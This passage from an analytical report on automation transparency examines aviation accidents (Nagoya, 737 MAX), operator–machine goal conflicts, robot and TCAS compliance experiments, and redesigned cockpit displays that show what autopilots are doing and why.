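The action report also had a subtler gap, in that it used the same words for two different behaviours. Before the autopilots came on, go-around mode controlled only the engine thrust and the flight director, the symbols that guide a pilot who is flying by hand. Once they came on, the system was also moving the stabiliser against the first officer's push. The investigators could not establish which pilot engaged the autopilots, or whether the first officer realised at once that they were on. A message such as "Autopilot raising nose against pilot input" would have been far more useful than a general statement of purpose.

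The lack of a displayed goal may have mattered at one later moment, when the stall protection raised the thrust. The annunciator showed the code THR-L, and the first officer reported that the throttle had "latched again". The code showed what the thrust system was doing but not that the goal was to prevent a stall. Displaying that goal plainly might have alerted the crew to how close the aircraft was to stalling, but it wouldn't have told them about the stabiliser, which was why the extra thrust pushed the nose up so sharply. The autopilots were already off by then, so they had no goal to display.

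A change to the controls looks more promising here than a change to the display, although no one can know what would have happened if one of the 12 factors had been removed. Before the accident, Airbus had offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus had only recommended it, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

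### The 737 MAX: no report of the action

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes give stronger support to those who blame hidden automation. A Lion Air flight from Jakarta crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*).

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, explain that Boeing fitted the MAX with larger engines, placed further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too far. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming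 air, was too high. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS when the angle was normal.

In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstruct the Lion Air flight from the pilots' point of view. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning of an imminent stall. Alerts then showed that the left and right altitude and airspeed readings differed. Retracting the flaps armed MCAS, although the crew could not have known this. MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and the captain repeatedly corrected it with a thumb switch without mentioning it to the first officer. He then handed over the controls to the first officer, who did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

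The crew had plenty of warnings, but none indicated that MCAS was acting. Boeing had also left the system out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the MAX, so the crew could not learn about it from any part of what Norman calls the system image. Cables connect a hand wheel in the cockpit to the stabiliser, so the wheel's movement was a clue. But several systems can move the stabiliser, and the wheel doesn't show which one is doing so.

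This ambiguity mattered because pulling back on the control column stops an autopilot that is wrongly pushing the nose down, but does not stop MCAS. The cut-off switch under the column was designed not to work while MCAS was active. To the pilot, the same action works on one occasion and fails on another for no visible reason. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the pilot could answer neither "what is it doing now?" nor "what will it do next?" They suggest a conspicuous mode indication, an alert or better training.

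Telling the crew the system's goal might not have helped much, because the goal was reasonable and the mistake was in what triggered the system. "Matching the handling of earlier 737s" would have been accurate but useless to a crew in trouble. "Preventing a stall" is easier to understand, but it could have made matters worse by appearing to confirm the false stall warning that the captain was already getting from the shaking column.

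An action report such as "MCAS moving nose down" would have shown the crew which system they were fighting. Information on the trigger could have shown them that MCAS was acting on a bad reading. The aircraft was supposed to alert the crew when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert was not working, and the US House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX describes how that happened.

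Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022), in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, call the crashes "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency". In an earlier report, they wrote that pilots had no way to infer the "intentions, activation, and behavior" of MCAS. That seems right for the Lion Air crew, but the phrase covers three kinds of information. The crashes cannot show that the lack of information about intentions mattered most, because the lack of information about activation and behaviour could alone explain the crew's confusion.

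Skraaning and colleagues also show that the silence was partly deliberate. Boeing considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, though not one to show that it was active. It later folded the warning into an indicator for another system. In emails, Boeing asked the regulator to agree to remove MCAS from the crew manual. Meeting minutes record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. These documents support Mumaw's view that certification and training costs shape what pilots see, at least in this case.

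The same researchers don't conclude that every automatic function should report to the operator. They point to electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects skids and saves thousands of lives a year, and warn that too much information can overload people. They also wonder whether a silent MCAS could have been safe if it had compared several sensors before acting. The case for displaying an automatic function therefore depends partly on how likely the operator is to need to step in.

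The Ethiopian Airlines crash makes it harder to treat the pilots' ignorance of MCAS as a complete explanation. Barshi and colleagues write that this crew "supposedly knew about MCAS" and had received refresher training on how to disable it. If so, knowing that the system existed and how to turn it off did not save them. A live message might have helped them recognise sooner that MCAS was acting, but it would have reported only the action, without the reason for it.

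## Conflicts between operator and machine: the reasoning and the experiments

A goal conflict arises when the operator and the machine work towards incompatible outcomes, as at Nagoya, where the first officer was trying to land while the autopilots were directing the aircraft to climb. The operator can let the machine continue, override it and take control, or give it a different target. The right choice depends on the machine's goal, so feedback that omits the goal could do more harm in a conflict than in routine monitoring.

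*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) describes a conflict as the inability of one or more agents to reach a goal that matters. Ending the conflict requires someone to revise or drop a goal. Automation follows rules its designers set in advance, so in practice the operator usually has to give way or take over. Operators who don't know the machine's goal cannot weigh it against their own.

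Watching the machine more closely often doesn't help an operator identify its goal, because several goals can produce the same action. An airliner that levels off during a descent may be keeping to an altitude limit, slowing down or, as Sherry and colleagues add, waiting to intercept the radio beam that leads down to the runway. A more accurate altimeter would not help the pilot work out which. The pilot can distinguish the goals later, when they call for different actions, but may have to decide what to do before then.

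Two pilots can settle a conflict by talking. If the first officer levels off unexpectedly, the captain can ask why, and either may change their mind after hearing the other. The designers of an autopilot made their decisions years earlier, for the situations they had in mind, and are not in the cockpit to explain those decisions or adapt them to the present situation.

Designers can look for conflicts in advance. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais modelled two real cases as Petri nets, which are diagrams of a system's possible states and the events that move it between them. They treated the operator and the autopilot as two agents, and conflicts appeared as deadlocks, or states the model cannot leave. The method works only if designers include the relevant actions in the model.

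### A worked example

In an invented example, a robot inspecting a tunnel stops and turns back, although the operator can see nothing wrong on the camera. It may be avoiding gas, which is invisible and would destroy it. Or it may be saving enough charge for the return journey, under a rule that doesn't apply today because a crew is waiting to collect it at the far end.

The operator puts the chance of gas at 0.3 and of the battery rule at 0.7. The penalty is 100 for wrongly overriding the robot, because the robot is lost, and 10 for wrongly complying, because someone has to repeat the inspection.

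| Operator's choice | Loss if gas (0.3) | Loss if battery rule (0.7) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Override | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Learn the goal, then choose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the display doesn't show the goal, the expected loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7 for complying and 0.3 × 100 = 30 for overriding. The operator should therefore comply, even though the robot is probably turning back for no good reason. With these losses, complying is better whenever the chance of gas is above 1 in 11. If the display shows the goal, the operator can comply when there is gas and override when there isn't, and the expected loss falls to 0.

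That assumes the display is always right. If it named the correct goal 90% of the time, an operator who acted on it would have an expected loss of 3.7, of which 3 comes from the rare cases of driving into gas. If it were right less than about 81% of the time, the operator would do better to ignore the display and always comply.

A message stating the trigger, such as "Gas detected" or "Battery at 30%", would also be enough here. Showing the goal is essential only when the operator cannot work it out from the trigger, as when a car brakes for a vehicle ahead and may or may not speed up again afterwards.

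### A descent that will not steepen

Airline pilots face a version of this problem in practice when air traffic control asks them to descend faster. In the Australian survey of pilots, difficult instructions from controllers during descent and approach were the most common reason for working around the automation.

Extending the airbrakes steepens the descent in some modes, but not when the software is holding its computed path. Sherry and colleagues describe the same confusion among pilots who add thrust. The path leads to a point 50 feet above the start of the runway. Thrust speeds the aircraft up along this path and airbrakes slow it down, but it still passes every point at the planned height. Flying faster does increase the rate of descent slightly, by about 100 feet a minute for 20 extra knots on a three-degree slope.

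The pilot wants to descend faster, while the software is acting to keep the aircraft on the path. These goals conflict, but the pilot may not realise it because the aircraft is descending as it should. The thrust levers and airbrakes change how the aircraft flies the path, not the path itself. A pilot who knew the software's goal could change the target by entering a new altitude restriction, override the path by selecting another descent mode, or stay on the path and tell the controller that a faster descent isn't possible.

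A pilot who keeps adding thrust could become more confused. When the aircraft exceeds the planned speed by a certain margin, typically 20 knots, the software stops holding the path and starts controlling speed. Cockpit displays generally don't show this margin, so the pilot could see no useful effect for a while and then a sudden change in how the aircraft flies.

Pilots need to know this goal but might not know it. Sherry and colleagues don't say how often this happens. The mode's name, VNAV-PATH, hints at the goal, but this helps only pilots who know that the computer has calculated a path and roughly where it runs. Cockpit displays did not show details such as how far before a waypoint the aircraft would start to slow down.

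### The robot that kept driving away

Dehais and colleagues created a goal conflict with a real ground robot. The 13 participants, all French defence staff with experience of operating robots, sat indoors and worked from a screen showing the robot's camera view, a map, its battery level, its mode and the current mission stage. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a metal target. The participant then took over with a joystick to read the short messages on the target's two sides, which required bringing the camera within 1.5 metres.

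During this task, the experimenters triggered a low-battery event, which the robot was programmed to respond to by taking the shortest route back to base. The participant could still control the robot with the joystick, but whenever they let go, it started to drive away.

Nine of the 13 persisted with the target and kept taking control back, although their instructions were to let the robot go. They later said that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had not noticed the low battery or any other change on the screen, despite having 50 seconds to do so. The other four quickly noticed the problem and let the robot return.

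Eye tracking supported these accounts. None of the nine looked at the battery indicator during the conflict, while all of the other four did. The nine spent 95% of their viewing time on the camera picture, compared with 82% for the four. They looked at about three areas of the screen on average, while the four looked at about eight. Their heart rate was about 17 beats a minute above its resting level, compared with about 3 for the four.

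The screen in this experiment showed the robot's action, its trigger and its goal, so the results are not evidence that operators struggle when they don't know a machine's goal. The mission stage changed from "Search target" to "Back to base", the mode indicator flashed "Supervised" twice, and the battery icon turned orange above the words "Low battery". The participants had also practised this situation during 20 minutes of training, and the experimenters had checked that they understood what the robot would do. The experiment tested whether people notice such information when they are busy.

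Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict caused the participants to persist and narrowed their attention. This is hard to establish because the study had no comparison group whose battery ran low without a conflict. Before the conflict began, the nine were already spending more time on the camera picture with each stage, as one would expect in a task that depended on the camera. They may have missed the alerts because they were concentrating, and only then come into conflict with the robot. The four who noticed had been looking around the screen more from the start. Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that they tested only one kind of event.

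### Blanking the screen

If operators overlook the alerts, adding another one may not help, so the same laboratory tried removing information. Using the same robot and scenario, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (*Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, 2011) randomly assigned 23 people to a control group of 12 and a group of 11 who received what the researchers called a cognitive countermeasure.

When the battery ran low, the countermeasure worked as follows:

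1. The camera picture disappeared for one second.
2. An explanation of the robot's behaviour took its place for three seconds.
3. The picture returned with the explanation on top of it for another three seconds.
4. The explanation disappeared.

The robot stood still throughout. In the control group, eight of 12 participants persisted with the target, much as in the other experiment. In the countermeasure group, all 11 noticed the low battery and understood what the robot was doing, and ten gave up on the target. A difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 100 such experiments (Fisher's exact test on the counts, p = 0.009). Heart rate during the conflict was about 11 beats a minute above resting level in the control group and less than 2 above it in the countermeasure group.

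This is good evidence that a blank screen, an explanation and a stationary robot work in combination, but it doesn't separate their effects. The eye-tracking results suggest that the blank screen accounted for much of the effect. Within the first second, before any explanation had appeared, nine of the 11 participants looked away from the camera area. Five of them looked at the battery gauge and three at the mission stage, where they could find out what was happening. Testing one group with only the blank screen and another with only the explanation would have shown how much each contributed.

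The results also suggest that most of these clashes were not real disagreements about priorities, because nearly everyone who understood the robot's goal gave up their own. However, showing the goal can clear up an operator's confusion without ending the conflict. The one exception among the participants knew about the battery but believed it had enough power left, and continued for the full 50 seconds. In an earlier flight simulator study, two of the 13 pilots who received a countermeasure also continued their landing although they knew it was dangerous.

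Dehais and colleagues regard the technique as a last resort for highly hazardous situations where ordinary alerts have failed, because removing information even briefly could be dangerous.

### Pilots and collision alerts

Pilots can also come into conflict with a machine whose goal they know and share. One example is the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs pilots to climb, descend or level off to avoid colliding with another aircraft.

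*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) gives a simplified account of how the system chooses a command. The system first projects the effect of climbing or descending, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance from the other aircraft. It then projects the effect of particular commands in that direction, such as levelling off or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. Both steps assume that the pilot will respond after five seconds. Modelling suggests that having the system on one of the two aircraft cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight.

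Pilots often don't respond as the system's designers assume. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) summarises a simulator study in which airline pilots approached a runway in cloud while an aircraft on a parallel approach strayed towards them. When a modified TCAS gave a command, the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed in 40% of cases. They came dangerously close to the other aircraft more often when they didn't follow the command.

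Some of the pilots had improved traffic displays that marked where the other aircraft should have been. They liked these displays, but followed the commands significantly less often and had more near misses. Pritchett and Hansman suggest that a clearer picture may have convinced pilots that they didn't need to climb or descend. Giving operators more information about the traffic doesn't tell them more about the machine, and it may encourage them to trust their own judgement when the machine's is better.

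A second experiment helped explain the disagreement. Nineteen people, only two of them airline pilots, pressed a button when they thought the other aircraft was straying towards them. On average they reacted when it was 1,346 feet to the side, regardless of how fast it was approaching. In 42% of the cases where it approached quickly, they reacted too late for any of the six available manoeuvres to work. TCAS estimates the time left before a collision, so it can call for action while the other aircraft still looks comfortably far away.

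The people and the machine therefore had the same goal but different reasoning. In a third experiment, Pritchett and Hansman tested whether showing the machine's reasoning would help. Twelve people, none of them airline pilots, each completed 36 runs with different combinations of alerts and displays. Some alerts used a simple criterion, a fixed zone between the two approach paths that neither aircraft should enter. Others used a criterion developed at MIT, which drew a boundary around the aircraft based on the probability of a collision. The MIT criterion was more accurate, but its boundary changed shape every second. The display showed the fixed zone, the changing boundary, or neither.

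Without alerts, people reacted closer to whichever criterion the display showed. With alerts, they tended to react closest to the MIT alert when the display showed the MIT boundary, and furthest from it when the display showed the simple zone. However, their reactions to the MIT alerts varied too much for that difference to be statistically significant.

Pritchett's *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* describes a larger follow-up in which 45 people each completed 45 runs. Matching and mismatched displays did have significant effects in the same directions, and showing the MIT boundary led to earlier and safer decisions. But people usually reacted later than either criterion called for, so it is unclear whether they had adopted the machine's reasoning or just reacted sooner because of the extra line on the display.

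These experiments tested a display of the machine's reasoning, because the boundaries showed the criteria for giving an alert. A companion paper, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997), recommends showing the system's "decision-making objectives" as well as its thresholds, which comes closer to showing a goal. The experiments did not test a display of objectives. The paper lists three reasons why pilots check a command before following it: they may fear that the system has failed, trust their own decisions more, or believe that the system lacks relevant information or has different objectives. Only part of the third reason involves the system's goal.

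Later research gives less reason for optimism about displays. In Pritchett and Fleming's *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013), airline pilots flew in a simulator with a working TCAS and an air traffic controller who managed busy traffic into Dallas-Fort Worth. The pilots fully complied with the advisories in 68% of runs. Changes to the traffic display made no significant difference, but a training programme was effective.

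### How often pilots follow the commands

The most detailed recent figures come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe. The study used 12 months of radar data from core European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours and including 1,176 initial commands that lasted at least eight seconds.

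Michalski and Drozdowski used two methods to judge whether pilots had complied. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed at a given moment. This can be unfair to a pilot who is climbing when the command to descend arrives, who can respond exactly as the system assumes and still fall short after eight seconds. Method B allows for this by giving the pilot five seconds to react and then calculating what the aircraft could have achieved.

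After eight seconds, 37.9% of responses were correct by method A and 55.0% by method B. After 12 seconds, the figures were 55.1% and 53.7%. For commands to climb or descend, compliance never exceeded 33% by either method.

The methods differ most on the worst kind of error, moving in the opposite direction to the command. According to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, method A put 34% of responses at eight seconds in this category, and method B only 1%. Method A probably overcounts, because it can include pilots who are still reversing a climb or descent.

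SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* reports an estimate, from a voluntary survey of 3,800 pilots, that only about 11% of commands were not followed. This is close to the radar study's result if weak responses count as following the command. By method B, 55.0% of pilots in that study complied, and another 31.4% were moving in the right direction after eight seconds, but too slowly. The remaining 13.6% did something else. Pilots who respond weakly probably think they are following the command.

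| Evidence | What counted as not following | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 questionnaires, cited by Pritchett and Hansman | Pilot deliberately did not follow the command | 24.7% of commands |
| Simulator study, summarised by Pritchett and Hansman | Aircraft did not reach the commanded vertical speed | 40% of cases |
| Simulator study by Pritchett and Fleming | Anything less than full compliance | 32% of runs |
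| Pilot survey, reported by SKYbrary | Pilot reported not following, or not as commanded | About 11% of commands |
| Radar study by Michalski and Drozdowski | Incorrect vertical speed after eight seconds | 62.1% (method A) or 45.0% (method B) |

The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. In the survey, the most common reason was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it (45% of commands not followed). The next most common reasons were that the command ended before the pilot could respond (15%) and that the aircraft was close to the ground (11%). None of these reasons suggests that pilots didn't know what the system was for. A pilot who looks out of the window is checking what triggered the command, and may conclude that it doesn't justify the command.

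### Obeying without reasons

Many aviation authorities would say that pilots should not weigh up these commands at all. Under the international rule, pilots must follow every TCAS command, even when they can see the other aircraft, unless doing so would endanger their own aircraft. On this view, explaining the commands only leads pilots to deliberate when they should be acting.

There are good arguments for requiring pilots to follow TCAS commands. *Mandatory Adherence to TCAS RA*, from the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, warns that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that caused the command, and that the pilot may misjudge the situation by eye. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two systems coordinate and send the aircraft in opposite directions, so a pilot who does not respond or does the opposite also undermines the other pilot's manoeuvre.

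Eurocontrol's *Follow the RA!* (2002) describes such a case. A Boeing 737 and an ATR 72 were flying towards each other at about 7,000 feet. The 737's pilot received a command to climb but kept following an air traffic control instruction to descend to 6,000 feet, while the ATR 72 received a command to descend. They crossed less than a nautical mile apart, and the ATR 72 descended so far that it came into conflict with a third aircraft at 5,000 feet. If the 737 had climbed, each aircraft would have needed to move only 300 feet to pass 600 feet apart.

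In 2011, two Boeing 757s came into conflict after a controller misread the altitude labels on a radar display. One crew did not respond to a command to climb and kept descending, reporting that they had the other aircraft in sight throughout. The other crew had correctly started to descend, and TCAS then had to command them to climb instead.

The tunnel robot calculation also supports obeying the machine in emergencies. If the penalty for wrongly overriding it were 10,000 instead of 100, the operator should comply whenever the chance of a real hazard was above about 1 in 1,000. Reading an explanation also takes time. If the delay would do more harm than the explanation could prevent, the operator is better off without it.

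But the rule of obedience requires a reliable machine, and on the 737 MAX the automation was acting on a false reading. Pilots must also still decide whether a command would endanger the aircraft. SKYbrary estimates that about 38% of the commands that pilots did not follow may have involved legitimate reasons, such as high ground, a false command or one too brief to act on.

Giving operators a rule also doesn't guarantee that they will follow it. The robot operators in France had a simple rule, to let the robot go back immediately if its battery was low, but most didn't follow it because they didn't notice that it applied. Pilots have had clear instructions about TCAS for decades, yet they still respond incorrectly to many of its commands.

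One alternative is to leave less for the pilot to do. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow TCAS commands through the autopilot and the flight director. In the simulator study by Pritchett and Fleming, an automatic response increased the share of commands that pilots followed fully, but it greatly reduced compliance with commands to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because flying towards the other aircraft's level looks like a mistake. If so, they particularly need to understand the reasoning behind this command, and training could explain it before an emergency.

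Pilots have unusually good reason to obey collision alerts, because they have only seconds to act and already want to avoid a collision. The case for obedience is much weaker for an air traffic controller considering a machine's advice about aircraft that are still minutes apart, or for a refinery operator whose control system is set to meet an engineer's cost target.

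## Displays rebuilt to show the machine's goal, in aircraft and refineries

Feary and colleagues surveyed MD-11 pilots and also rebuilt the aircraft's flight mode annunciator to describe the flight computer's goal. They tested the new display in a simulator with pilots who flew the MD-11. The experiment is close to a direct test of displaying the goal, although the new labels also differed from the old ones in other ways.

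### Two descents under one label

The MD-11's computer tries to follow the descent path it has calculated. Two situations can take the aircraft off that path, and the computer deals with them differently.

In the first case, air traffic control keeps the aircraft at its cruising altitude past the point where it should have started descending, so it is too high and has too much energy. The computer's goal is to get back to the path as quickly as possible, so it sets the engines to idle and flies the descent at about 10 knots below the maximum speed.

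In the second, the path itself is too steep. It becomes shallower lower down, so the computer keeps the speed constant instead of following the steep part, until the aircraft and the path meet again. The engines are at idle here too, but the target speed is lower.

The old annunciator showed almost the same thing in both cases. In an example from Feary and colleagues, it read "355 PITCH" and "IDLE 14000" when the aircraft was returning quickly to the path, and "340 PITCH" and "IDLE 14000" when it was waiting. PITCH means the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, and IDLE refers to the engines. The new display kept the target speed and altitude but replaced the two control modes with a single description, LATE DESCENT in the first case and DESCENT OVERSPEED in the second.

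The difference matters to the crew because, in a late descent, the high speed may surprise a pilot who doesn't know what it is for, and the aircraft is more likely to miss a later altitude restriction. The overspeed behaviour is an automatic protection that begins without pilot action.

The new display had eight such labels, including CLIMB, CRUISE and EARLY DESCENT. Feary and colleagues regard them as statements of the computer's intention. But LATE DESCENT describes the aircraft's situation, which is closer to a trigger than a goal. Pilots need to have learned that the computer responds by returning the aircraft quickly to the path. "Regaining path" would have stated the goal directly.

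The researchers' fuller design, which they did not test, had a second line to tell pilots where a target came from. For example, it labeled a target altitude of 15,000 feet "Clearance Altitude" and one of 3,000 feet "Constraint at Approach Fix".

### A flight to Seattle with eight stops

The 27 volunteers had all flown the MD-11 for at least a year, 25 of them for Federal Express and two for Swissair. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of nine:

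- **Baseline:** the old annunciator and no extra training.
- **Training:** the old annunciator, after a computer course the night before. The course took up to two hours and taught pilots how the climb and descent function works and how to infer its behaviour from the old labels.
- **Display:** the same course, illustrated with the new annunciator, followed by a flight with the new annunciator.

Each pilot flew from Portland to Seattle in a simulator with no motion or outside view, while an experimenter played both the other pilot and air traffic control. The pilots had to keep the automation fully on for as long as possible. The controller's instructions made the aircraft level off during the climb, start its descent early, and later fall behind its descent path.

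The experimenters stopped the simulator eight times and gave the pilots two tasks. One was a written quiz about what the aircraft was doing and where its speed and altitude targets came from. Pilots answered it for the next event at every stop, and for the current situation at seven stops. The other was to build the next annunciation by using sliding scales to move the right words and numbers into a window. The cockpit displays stayed on throughout.

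| Correct answers | Baseline | Training | Training and new display | Display group significantly better than baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the next annunciation | 79% | 86% | 91% | Yes |
| Current situation, whole quiz | 65% | 70% | 80% | Yes |
| Current situation, behaviour only | 60% | 70% | 83% | Yes |
| Next situation, whole quiz | 61% | 77% | 83% | Yes |
| Next situation, behaviour only | 60% | 75% | 78% | No |
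| Next situation, source of altitude target | 64% | 79% | 96% | Yes |

Two of these rows need correcting, and a third already includes a correction. The published percentages for the current situation seem to divide the scores by eight stops, although pilots answered at only seven. Dividing by seven gives 68%, 79% and 95% for naming the current behaviour, and 74%, 80% and 92% for the whole quiz. For the next situation, the paper's main text puts the baseline group at 79%, but the scores in the appendix give 61%, the figure in the table. That correction moves the baseline group from just ahead of the training group to well behind it, but the display group comes first either way.

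The training group did better than the baseline group on average, but never by a statistically significant margin.

### How much the new labels contributed

Only the comparison between the display group and the training group isolates the effect of the new annunciator, and its results are unclear because the main text and the appendix differ. The main text reports that the display group did significantly better than both other groups at building the next annunciation, while the appendix mentions only the baseline group. For the quiz about the next situation, the appendix reports a significant advantage over both groups, and the main text mentions only the baseline group. No group used the new annunciator without taking the course, so the experiment cannot show whether the labels would help a pilot without the training.

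The display group also had an easier task, as Feary and colleagues acknowledge. The quiz listed behaviours by the same names that the new annunciator used, so a pilot could read LATE DESCENT and tick "late descent", while pilots in the other groups first had to translate PITCH and IDLE into a behaviour. To build the next annunciation, the display group chose one label where the others chose two, and the researchers counted that one answer twice to make the totals comparable.

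The question about the source of the next altitude target is a fairer test, because neither annunciator gave the answer in words. The display group still scored much higher than the baseline group (96% against 64%). But the training group scored 79%, so nearly half of the difference could be due to the course. The question was also about where a number came from, which is quite different from the purpose of a manoeuvre.

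None of the eight stops occurred during a descent overspeed, so pilots did not have to distinguish the two situations that best illustrate the case for the new labels. At the stop in the late descent, eight of the nine pilots in the display group named the behaviour correctly, compared with four in the training group and five in the baseline group. This difference was not significant with such small groups.

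By chance, the display group had much less experience on the MD-11, averaging 604 hours against 1,022 in the training group and 1,672 in the baseline group. Feary and colleagues infer that equally experienced groups might have shown a larger benefit. That is plausible, but pilots with fewer hours may have been less used to the old labels and so had less to unlearn.

The pilots liked the new annunciator, and most wanted it on the company's MD-11s. Their main complaint was that it no longer showed whether pitch or thrust was controlling the speed. One pilot called this critical, because the aircraft's tail can strike the ground when pitch controls speed. Another felt surer of the phase of flight but had "not necessarily an understanding of the avionics". The experiment therefore compared showing the machine's goal with showing its actions. To find out what the goal adds to a report of actions,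 researchers would have to show both together.

All these scores measure pilots' knowledge. Pilots did not have to decide whether to override the computer, and the flight did not include the mix of automatic and pilot-selected modes that the researchers considered more troublesome. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a short course and plainer labels together help pilots understand what the automation is doing. It is much weaker evidence for the labels alone, and it hardly separates the effect of showing the goal from the effect of showing the trigger.

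### Drawing the descent

Designers can also make the computer's plan visible by drawing it. Airliners already had a map of the planned route seen from above, but pilots had to piece together the vertical plan from text. Vakil (1996), in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, points out that the vertical dimension therefore has the poorer display even though it is more complicated. Steering left or right controls only the aircraft's heading or track, by rolling. Climbing and descending involve both height and speed, and the automation can use either pitch or thrust to control each.

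Vakil's display showed the flight from the side. A magenta line marked the programmed path, and a green line showed where the aircraft would go if the automation carried on as it was. Circles on the green line marked mode changes, with green for programmed changes and yellow for those the automation would make by itself to protect the aircraft's speed. A strip along the top named the current and upcoming modes and their targets.

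Eight airline pilots tested the display at MIT. They watched a simulated flight as the monitoring pilot, while the researcher flew and sometimes made deliberate mistakes. Each pilot saw seven kinds of problem, once with the display and once without it, in different settings so that the second version wouldn't look familiar. A third of the scenarios had no problem. Pilots pressed a button and spoke when something concerned them, and kept a moving bar level as a side task.

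| Problem | Detection with the new display | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Speed falls too low in a steep climb | 60.6 seconds earlier | 95% |
| Speed rises too high in a steep descent | 40.3 seconds earlier | 95% |
| Ground signal for the landing approach fails | 17.2 seconds earlier | 80% |
| Tailwind pushes the aircraft off its path | 4.7 seconds earlier | Not significant |
| Aircraft suddenly climbs during the approach | 0.8 seconds later | Not significant |
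| Aircraft fails to level off | 46 feet less deviation | Not significant |
| Flying pilot selects the wrong altitude | 117 feet more deviation | Not significant |

The two clear gains came from projecting what the aircraft would do. The green line bent where the aircraft would run out of speed or exceed its limit, and pilots reported the problem before it happened. Several could also tell the controller by how much they would miss a restriction. The new display made little difference when pilots could already see the problem elsewhere. They noticed the failure to level off by looking at the altitude scale, and the wrong altitude by watching the researcher dial it in.

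In the tailwind scenario, the display showed a mode change and the aircraft leaving its path, but not the wind that caused them. No pilot mentioned the wind, with or without the display. Even a good projection may therefore leave the operator unaware of the cause.

Vakil based the sudden climb, the most interesting case for displaying goals, on a 1994 incident involving an Airbus A310 at Orly. In this scenario, the flying pilot has already selected the altitude to climb to if the crew abandons the landing, and then extends the flaps slightly too early. The aircraft is now too fast for its flap setting, so a protection mode takes over and climbs toward the selected altitude. Pilots saw the nose rise and abandoned the landing at once without needing to know the target, so the display could not have saved them much time. But with the display they understood the event better, because they noticed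 that the aircraft was climbing to an altitude the crew had selected.

When Vakil combined the ratings of pilots' understanding across all the scenarios, the ratings were better with the display, but only at the 90% confidence level rather than the usual 95%. The sample was small, and the pilots were volunteers who may have been unusually keen on new cockpit technology. Vakil meant the display to answer all three of Wiener's questions, including "why". For that question, it mostly shows the point at which a mode will change and the new mode's target, but not what the target is for.

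### Giving each control one job

Sherry and colleagues proposed two rules for redesigning the controls and displays together. Each button or knob should produce only one behaviour, and each behaviour should have its own display.

The wheel for setting vertical speed on a NASA research autopilot had two different effects, depending on when the pilot used it. If the pilot used it well before the aircraft reached its assigned altitude, the autopilot flew to that altitude and levelled off. If the pilot used it when the aircraft was close to that altitude, the autopilot cancelled the levelling-off and flew away from the assigned altitude. The annunciator showed the same words in both cases, and pilots often assumed that the aircraft would level off. A report of the autopilot's action, such as "descending at 1,000 feet a minute", would have been true in both cases. Pilots needed to know whether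 the autopilot's goal was still to level off at the assigned altitude.

Sherry and colleagues sketched a new control panel to go with their separate button for the descent path. Pilots would push a knob to take a speed or altitude from the flight plan, and pull it to use their own. A flashing label and a sound would signal when the aircraft captured the path. As in Norman's proposal for cars, less explanation is needed from the display because the pilot has chosen the goal.

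They also suggested a less drastic change, which was to put a small screen on the existing button. The screen would name the behaviour the button was about to produce, then update whenever the automation made a change by itself. These proposals were untested. The MD-11 experiment that Sherry and colleagues cite in support of them tested new labels on the annunciator but no new buttons.

In *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, Hutchins replaced most of the control panel with pictures. Autopilot modes appeared as icons, and the pilot touched one to select it. Conditions that differed in meaning were meant to look different, so that two pilots could see the state of the autopilot and reason about it together. A working prototype ran in a NASA simulator.

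A cheaper solution is to stop crews from using the automatic functions. According to Hutchins, Southwest did this on its Boeing 737s by fitting metal covers over the buttons for automatic vertical and lateral navigation. This removes the computer's hidden goals, but also everything useful that the functions do.

### Newer cockpit designs

Later projects have mostly tried to improve how displays show what the machine is doing and what it will do next. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US safety partnership, studied 18 events in which crews lost track of the aircraft's state. It then recommended new displays showing which data systems the automation was using in its current mode and which it would use in any mode it was about to enter.

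In *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues describe three NASA simulator studies that followed in 2016, 2018 and 2019. The studies tested ideas including a display that predicted mode changes and a diagram of how data flowed from the sensors to the automation and the pilots' instruments. The diagram showed valid data in green, data of reduced quality in white and invalid data in amber.

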